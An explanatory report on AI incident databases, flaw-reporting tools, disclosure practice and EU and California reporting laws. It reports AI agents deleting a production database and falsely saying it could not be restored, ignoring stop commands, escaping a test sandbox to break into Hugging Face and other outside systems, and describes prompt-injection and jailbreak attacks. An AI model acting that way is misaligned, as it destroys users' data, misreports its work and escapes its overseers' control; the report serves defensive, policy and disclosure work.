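The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event under a single number. Human editors check submissions and search for cases themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 incidents for August to October 2025, numbered 1153 to 1253. The database added 148 from May to July 2026 and about 210 more by mid-November.

Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that those figures depend partly on what the editors chose to research. They therefore don't show that harm from AI doubled in a year. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because false election videos there led Atherton to look for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Only 11 of the 148 are in the group for agents and cybersecurity. In one, a trading bot reportedly transferred $200,000 in digital tokens after somebody sent it instructions in Morse code.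 In Incident 1828, agents tried to exploit flaws in the website of the research group Epoch AI during another company's safety tests in late October.

The AI Incident Database has many users but little money. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that it had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that its hosting costs rose that December. McGregor doubts that charitable grants are suited to routine maintenance, and hopes that companies selling help with risk and compliance will pay for it.

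AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is broader because it also covers controversies in which nobody has established harm. Anyone can submit a case through a ten-question form.

The OECD's monitor relies on software for almost everything. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same event.
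2. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one then decides whether each remaining event is an incident, meaning that AI led to harm, or a hazard, meaning that it plausibly could.
3. The models repeat the classification for individual articles, and the majority can change the event's label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from up to three articles.
5. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model decides whether to merge them.

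The method covers far more news than a few editors could read, but its mistakes are easy to find. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin and listed a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6 as a hazard. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines a flaw that could expose private data with an unrelated case of sexualized images.

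The methodology names GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer models might make fewer mistakes. The OECD does not independently verify the monitor's information. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data to study which of 14 themes receive more or less press attention. That is a better use of the monitor than counting how often AI causes harm.

### The Replit deletion, EchoLeak and OpenClaw

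In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database that belonged to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin, and held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The table compares two entries for the case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* and the OECD monitor's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

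| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 |
| Certainty | Describes the events as reported | Describes them as fact |
| Lost data | The agent wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, which delayed recovery | "Permanent data loss" |
| Cause | Lack of capability or robustness, unintentional | Malfunction and misuse |
| What the system does | AI agent and coding assistant | Content generation and chatbots |

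The OECD entry seems to be wrong about the data, since the agent's claim that recovery was impossible was false. Neither entry gives the agent's version or a test that another company could run on its own agent. The AI Incident Database refers readers to a similar case involving Google's Gemini. ATLAS would not normally cover the deletion, because there was no attacker.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending an email, shows the reverse problem. Goldman (2025) reported that it was the first known attack to work on an agent without a click from the user. The AI Incident Database stores an article about it, Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but shows no incident number for it, probably because no customer is known to have suffered harm.

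EchoLeak has a CVE record, but its details vary by source. GCVE (2025) shows no version number and classifies the weakness as CWE-74 (general injection). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as CWE-77 (command injection). Neither uses MITRE's newer entry for prompt injection.

OpenClaw appears in four of the collections, in a different form each time. AVID repeats OpenClaw's CVE entries, and ATLAS describes attacks on it. The AI Incident Database has a case in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI safety director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. The OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026) combines flaws that exposed more than 170,000 OpenClaw installations with a separate flaw in ChatGPT. A company deciding whether to use OpenClaw would have to search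 all four collections and work out which records overlap.

### Seven tests

The next table judges four of the collections by what a defender would need from them.

| Test | AVID | MITRE ATLAS | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes, though titles can change | Date and title, but no number shown |
| Reproducible evidence | Often | Attack steps | Rarely | No |
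| Affected versions | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Removal of duplicates | Weak for scanner results | MITRE selects the cases | Editors group reports | Automatic, with mistakes |
| Links to CVE and CWE | Many CVE numbers | Some CVE numbers | No standard field | Occasional CVE numbers in the text |
| Coverage of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a small share | Yes |
| Use by defenders | Software for importing and exporting records | Attacks described as standard techniques | Mainly research, policy and compliance | Mainly policy |

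AVID and ATLAS are the most useful for protecting a system. The AI Incident Database is better for finding out what has happened to people, and its human editors make it more reliable than the larger OECD monitor. The last row describes what each collection is designed or known to support. None of them seems to publish figures on how many flaws companies fixed because of a record, so their effect on security is unknown.

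### Twelve ways to report a flaw

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including the six collections above, channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two security bodies, CERT/CC and CISA. The OECD's entry was a published framework because its public submission form was still in development. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

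The forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security flaw form, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS's. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters remain anonymous. Eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations, but AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC did not.

A long form discourages people from reporting, but a short one can leave the recipient unable to reproduce the flaw. Developers told the researchers that a model's name was not enough. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms had only a field for the model's name or a space for free text. Only Google's and CERT/CC's forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public, which affects how quickly the recipient has to act.

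People who had found a flaw in several companies' models also often asked the researchers where to report it. The usual answer was to submit much the same information on several forms. Some material is too dangerous to include in a report. For example, possessing sexual images of children, including synthetic ones, can be a crime even for someone reporting them, yet few reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

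### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response, works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. A "yes" to the third stops the report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.
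2. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30.
3. The tool produces a structured file that other software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server.
4. The tool suggests recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report by email or directly to their systems, converted to each recipient's format where necessary.

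By these questions, the Replit deletion would count as an incident and EchoLeak as a vulnerability, but reports of both could start on the same form. A common format also reduces conversion work, as the CVE list did for security databases. Twelve forms need 12 conversions to the common format, instead of 66, one for each pair of forms.

FLARE-AI is available as a demonstration, and some organizations have promised to receive its reports. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop it. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations on that list, which weakens their participation as evidence of adoption. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which led to improvements in the form. But Longpre and colleagues don't say how many reports have been sent through the finished tool, and they leave its effect on reporting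 and repairs for future research.

### Proposed databases, centres and scores

Some researchers would prefer a new system built for AI. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed an AI Vulnerability Database modelled on NVD. Each record would have 15 fields, including an "AI-CVE" number, details of the model, the root cause and ways to reduce the risk. A separate "AI-CWE" would list the underlying weaknesses.

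The sample record describes an attack that determines whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. It explains the attack and three defences clearly, but it also shows that the model field is hard to fill in, since it lists Facebook as the model's creator while the affected services belong to Google and Amazon. The sample weakness, "Inadequate Input Filtering", is as vague as the old label "input validation".

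An AI information-sharing centre would let its members warn each other about current attacks, often in private, as members of such centres already do in banking and other industries. The White House recommended creating one in July 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supported the idea in January 2026, when the centre was still only a proposal. A centre could spread warnings before a fix was ready, but private warnings would not give outsiders a lasting record.

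There is no separate series of identifiers for flaws in agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, plans to coordinate work on such flaws, and its AI arm has become a CVE Numbering Authority. According to TechInformed, the AI arm can initially assign ordinary CVE identifiers only to flaws in its own software tools.

CVSS severity scores measure damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Fazelnia and colleagues argue that these scores miss indirect harm, such as worse decisions, and that a fixed score becomes outdated when a model changes. They suggest recalculating scores after significant changes, but acknowledge that constant testing would be expensive.

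OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, adds a score for the agent itself. In a 2025 draft, an agent received up to ten points for features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. The draft combined these with CVSS as follows:

AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat factor

The threat factor is at most 1 and depends on whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw. Because the formula averages the CVSS score with the agent's points, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in an agent with 3 points gets at most 6.4. A company that ranked repairs by these scores might therefore fix it later than the same flaw in an ordinary program. Adding the agent's points to the CVSS score instead of averaging the two would avoid this.

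### A separate system or a larger CVE?

CVE already covers more AI vulnerabilities than supporters of a separate system often assume. AVID alone has copied dozens of CVE entries for AI software, yet Longpre and colleagues, citing NIST pages from 2020 and 2023, write that CVE has recorded only two vulnerabilities related to machine learning. Palo Alto Networks argues more convincingly that CVE has a specific gap because it doesn't cover malicious objects, such as a model with a hidden backdoor or a poisoned training dataset. It argues that extending CVE would be the fastest way to fill this gap, because security teams and their tools already use it.

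That argument is strong for flaws in AI products. Most of the AI-related entries that Maugeri found in CVE were familiar kinds of software flaw, and a second numbering system would bring back the problem that CVE was created to solve. The argument would weaken if companies kept refusing to assign identifiers to serious flaws in their online services, because a separate public list might then be the only way to record them.

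The case for separate records is stronger when the problem isn't a flaw in one product. A jailbreak that works on ten models is easier to track as one technique with ten test results than as ten CVE entries. Harm that involves no attacker also needs a record, even if nobody ever finds the exact cause. CVE's staff and volunteers, who already struggle to keep up with software flaws, are poorly placed to investigate such cases.

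The most practical improvement would be for each collection to cite the others' identifiers in a standard field. Some entries already include such identifiers. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), for example, gives a CVE number in its summary. With a standard field, a security team could trace a flaw to the harm it caused, and an incident editor could check whether a company had fixed the cause. The links would require little new software, but they would be useful only while both databases stayed online, and the AI Incident Database is still looking for steady funding.

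## How AI flaws are reported to vendors and made public

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet, and what to do if the vendor ignores the report. Researchers and software companies took about 25 years to agree on common practices. AI companies have adopted some of these practices, but in 2025 more than a third of them had no public channel for reporting flaws, and many policies excluded jailbreaks and other failures of the model itself. Laws in Europe and California now require some companies to report serious incidents, though few of the known agent failures would have to be reported.

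### From BugTraq to the 90-day deadline

In its early years, CERT/CC usually published nothing about a flaw until the vendor had a fix ready. The BugTraq mailing list made *full disclosure* practical, a policy under which the finder publishes everything about a flaw, often including a working attack, without waiting for the vendor. Supporters said that vendors ignored private reports and that users needed the details to protect themselves. Opponents said that criminals could use the details before anyone had installed a fix.

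Jeff Forristal, who had described SQL injection in Phrack as Rain Forest Puppy, proposed a compromise in 2000. His RFPolicy gave the vendor five working days to answer a report. The finder would withhold the details while the vendor worked on a fix and stayed in touch, but could publish if the vendor stopped responding. In October of that year, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after receiving a report, even if the vendor had no patch. In 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal, a security researcher, proposed a formal disclosure process to the internet's main technical standards body, but withdrew it after members objected that the subject was outside the body's scope.

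Vendors liked the term "responsible disclosure", but it caused arguments because it implied that anyone who published a flaw early was irresponsible. In June 2010 a Google researcher published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, and the next month Microsoft switched to the more neutral "coordinated disclosure". In 2014 the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 set out how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. The same year Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and gives vendors 90 days to fix them. Google reported in 2019 that vendors had met the deadline for about 96% of the team's findings.

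Payment and legal protection developed separately. Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its browser in 1995, but few large companies ran such a programme, known as a *bug bounty*, until Google began paying for flaws in its own products in 2010. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith or restrict their accounts. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

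| Step | Date | Years after CERT/CC's founding |
|---|---|---|
| BugTraq opens | November 1993 | 4.9 |
| Netscape's bug bounty | October 1995 | 6.8 |
| RFPolicy and CERT/CC's 45-day rule | 2000 | About 12 |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | February 2014 | 25.2 |
| Project Zero's 90-day deadline | July 2014 | 25.6 |
| US policy on good-faith research | May 2022 | 33.4 |

The practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a delay was familiar by about 2000. Working out the length of the delay, the money and the law took most of the time after that.

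### What 264 AI vendors accept

The best evidence on AI companies' policies comes from Piao, Li and Woods's *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. The sample covers companies that make AI products and excludes those that only put a chatbot on their website.

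Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. About 40% paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies (8%) offered only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms that had no channel.

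The 48 policies contained 140 statements about whether a particular type of AI flaw was in scope. The table gives the counts for the most informative types. These counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, since the paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17% in one place and 14% in another.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
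| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Corrupted training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept a flaw most readily when the reporter describes what an attacker gains. The categories overlap, so a reporter has some choice in how to describe a flaw. Someone who used prompt injection to read another customer's files could report it as "prompt injection", which four policies exclude, or as "access to another customer's data", which none excludes. The sample is small, and a different set of companies could easily change the order of the middle rows.

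The 18% figure probably understates how many companies would deal with an AI flaw. Piao and colleagues found 115 vendors whose own policies did not mention AI, but one of them, the coding-tool maker Cursor, had fixed a flaw that let prompt injection run code on a user's computer. Another eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed people reporting AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. Only seven companies explicitly refused all AI reports, and one of those, the bank Nubank, called its refusal temporary.

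### Did policies trail research?

Disclosure policies have lagged behind research, most clearly for model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Overall, 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 46% of the academic papers and 45% of the incidents in the study.

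One date in the study should not count as evidence that vendors recognized prompt injection before researchers did. Piao and colleagues report that Asana, a project management software company, had a "Special note on prompt injection" in its policy in 2020. They date it to March in one passage and June in another. Either date is more than two years before the first known use of the term, and GPT-3, the model on which people first demonstrated the attack, had barely been released. Most likely, an archive or change log attached later wording to an older version of the page.

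Excluding Asana, the record for prompt injection is mixed. Some vendors probably responded within about a year of the name appearing in September 2022, much faster than for model extraction. But by August 2025, the study found only 14 mentions of prompt injection, so at most about 5% of the 264 companies had said whether they accepted it.

The study also compared the policies with 320 cases from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The gap is partly due to skewed data, because journalists write about offensive chatbots more often than about stolen models, and security flaws that companies fix quietly don't make the news. Vendors may also have handled AI flaws under generally worded policies long before those policies named them.

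### Why AI flaws strain the old customs

Coordinated disclosure works best when the vendor can reproduce the flaw, repair it, and then agree that publication is safe. Because a language model's answers vary, even the first step can fail. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A vendor who tries it ten times will see nothing go wrong with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

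If an attack works 5% of the time, the vendor would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. After a repair, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a success to be 95% confident that the success rate has fallen below 1%. Few reporting forms were designed to include results from repeated attempts.

A vendor may also be unable to repair an AI flaw directly. In 2023, researchers led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published after 90 days. That gave OpenAI time to block the request, but the researchers warned that blocking it would not remove the memorized text from the model.

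Some AI flaws can be reported privately and fixed before they are made public, as with older kinds of software flaw. Carlini and others found a way to extract part of a commercial model through its programming interface. They told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the researchers published in March 2024. The companies could fix the flaw because it lay in what the service revealed, not in how the model had learned to behave.

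A single technique can affect many vendors. In July 2023, researchers showed that strings of odd characters developed on freely available models could also get forbidden answers out of several companies' chatbots. Ordinary software has similar cases, such as Spectre, which CERT/CC has long coordinated, but the affected companies can usually be identified from a shared component or standard. A jailbreak may work on a model with no known connection to the one it was found on. Longpre and colleagues note that companies don't normally pass such reports on.

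An AI flaw can also cause harm unrelated to traditional security, as when a model gives dangerous medical advice without leaking data or giving an intruder access. Security staff know how to rate a data leak but are less able to judge medical advice or discrimination. Sending such reports to another team is reasonable, as long as that team can act on them.

Bieringer and colleagues expect agents to make flaws harder to report. An agent can end up taking a harmful action through a series of ordinary steps, with no single malicious input for a reporter to submit. Reproducing the failure may require the same tools, memory and other agents, and they knew of no reporting procedure that records all of these.

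### Reasons for exclusion, and the replies

The most common reason vendors gave for excluding AI flaws, cited by eight companies, was that the reporter had shown no real effect on security. Google argues similarly that a jailbreak usually "impacts a user's own session", so only the person who carries it out sees the result. Seven companies said the reported behaviour was to be expected from a language model.

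This is a good argument for excluding ordinary jailbreaks from a security bounty. It is weaker for an agent, which may read the same text in an email from someone else, and for answers that help someone harm a third party. Some policies therefore make exceptions. Priceline, a travel company, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that an attacker could exploit "in a meaningful way".

Five vendors excluded flaws that they could not reproduce consistently. A company that receives thousands of reports has to reject unsupported ones, but requiring an attack to work every time would also exclude dangerous attacks. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time is practical for someone who can send 1,000 emails. Under a fairer rule, vendors would ask reporters for the number of attempts and successes.

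Two vendors said they could not patch the problem. OpenAI's policy described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues observe that such statements amount to admitting that companies sell products they cannot fully fix. They recommend that vendors at least collect reports of content problems, follow the trends and let outside researchers study the data, though they do not conclude that every such problem belongs in a bug bounty.

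In a position paper, Bieringer and colleagues expect that handling each attack carefully would soon overwhelm a vendor's staff, because attacks vary from one query to the next. They propose that an independent organization receive reports in a machine-readable format, check them, and protect the companies' secrets. They reject a national government body for this role, citing the uncertainty over MITRE's funding in 2025. They also reject insurance companies, despite the insurers' interest in the data.

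An independent organization could help most with techniques that affect many models. It is less obviously useful for a flaw such as EchoLeak, where one company controlled the product and could fix it. There, an intermediary might only add delay. The paper also leaves open who would fund the organization, and funding is already a problem for the AI Incident Database.

Publication is the hardest part to settle when a flaw has no patch. OpenAI asks finders of ordinary security flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and says it will discuss when to publish once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation". It aims to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for the later steps. Accepting mitigation is sensible because some flaws have no complete fix, but without a deadline the vendor alone decides when the mitigation is sufficient. RFPolicy tried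 to solve this problem in 2000.

### Safety bounties, safe harbour and sharing

Several AI companies that excluded jailbreaks from their ordinary bounties began to pay for particularly serious ones in separate programmes. In February 2025 Anthropic offered the public up to $20,000 to defeat a new safety filter. Four people got past all eight levels of the test, one of them with a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. In July OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biology and chemistry.

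A universal jailbreak avoids two of the vendors' usual objections because it works repeatedly and its effect is easy to judge, since the company has chosen the questions. But OpenAI accepted only selected applicants and required them to keep their findings confidential. Programmes like this improve one company's product, while its competitors and users learn little.

Google's AI bounty programme of October 2025 focused on the actions an AI system takes. The highest rewards, up to $30,000, were for "rogue actions", such as an assistant unlocking somebody's front door because of a hidden instruction. Google still excluded jailbreaks and harmful content and asked users to report them through the product. This division suits agents well because it covers the most direct damage an attacker can do through them, but it leaves out harmful actions that nobody provoked.

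Bounty programmes do not yet have a standard way to price AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that published rewards for them. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaw.

AI researchers need safe harbour from more than legal action, because most of them work through an ordinary account. A company's terms usually forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account closures. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such testing, largely because the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would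 not change.

Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Companies with detailed policies are more likely both to mention AI and to include legal terms, so the difference doesn't mean that AI research is well protected. A safe harbour often covers only testing within the policy's scope. If jailbreaks are out of scope, a researcher who reports one may have no protection. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms for good-faith AI research in January 2026, but each company has to choose to adopt them.

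Sharing between laboratories has also become more formal. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that they had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Under the agreement, the largest companies could quickly warn each other about a new jailbreak. The hundreds of smaller vendors that build on their models are not members, and some will be the first to receive a report about a flaw in a model they don't control. Piao and colleagues suggest that these vendors either forward such reports or say publicly whose model they use.

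### The duty to report to the EU's AI Office

Until recently, an AI company could usually decide whether to tell a government about a failure. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers the same month, to demand information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

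The first important case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

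According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had not filed formal reports on two incidents involving its agents. In one, the agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other became public in September, when independent researchers revealed that the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online store of software components, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems to carry out harmless tasks and get public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

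The law does not clearly define how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. Its definition covers death or serious injury to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not explicitly include breaking into another company's computers. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident seems to have been its most serious known one.

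It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before release. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question in October, when it reported an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. If the Act covers only released products, it will miss some of the most serious failures, because companies test their most capable models before release.

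By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Outsiders made the RubyGems case public, which supports that complaint.

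### Article 73, the Cyber Resilience Act and SB 53

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires companies that supply *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruption. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on what it is used for, not on how easily someone can attack it. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to run critical infrastructure. A general office assistant or coding agent would not normally count.

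The copy of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for that article. But EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU governments approved changes to the Act in June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, explains that these moved the main deadline for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and gave other high-risk systems until August 2028. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until the rules for the systems it covers apply, whatever its formal status. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the changes as mostly cosmetic and says they only buy the EU time.

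The Commission could use that time to clarify what companies must report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a first draft. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft explains what makes an incident serious and how the duty to report it interacts with reporting rules in other EU laws. These rules overlap, so one attack on an agent could require reports to different authorities under several laws.

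The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to traditional vulnerability reporting. It applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. Under the law, these duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most other requirements, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, apply from 11 December 2027. Stand-alone online services are mostly outside its scope, as are many non-commercial open-source projects.

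Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition covers loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

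The next table applies the four duties to three real cases and a hypothetical one, as if all four had happened in December 2026. No court has ruled on such cases, so the answers are based on the wording of the laws.

| Case | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, with no known victims | No | No | No | No |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
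| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI reported it | No | Unclear | Only if the deception rule applies |
| Criminals hijack an installed coding agent through a tool description | Only if serious harm follows | No | Yes | Only in a catastrophe |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the widest range of agent failures that involve an attacker. Poisoned tool descriptions, corrupted memory, misuse of a user's authority and spread between agents could all qualify, provided somebody exploits them in a product subject to the Act. The AI Act and SB 53 are more relevant to harm with no attacker, but both set a high threshold. For example, an agent that sorts job applications could come under Article 73 of the AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply, if a fault made it reject people because of their ethnic origin.

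These duties usually don't apply to a flaw that a researcher finds before anyone exploits it, however serious it could become. The vendor's policy and the researcher's persistence still mainly determine whether the vendor hears about the flaw, fixes it and tells the public.
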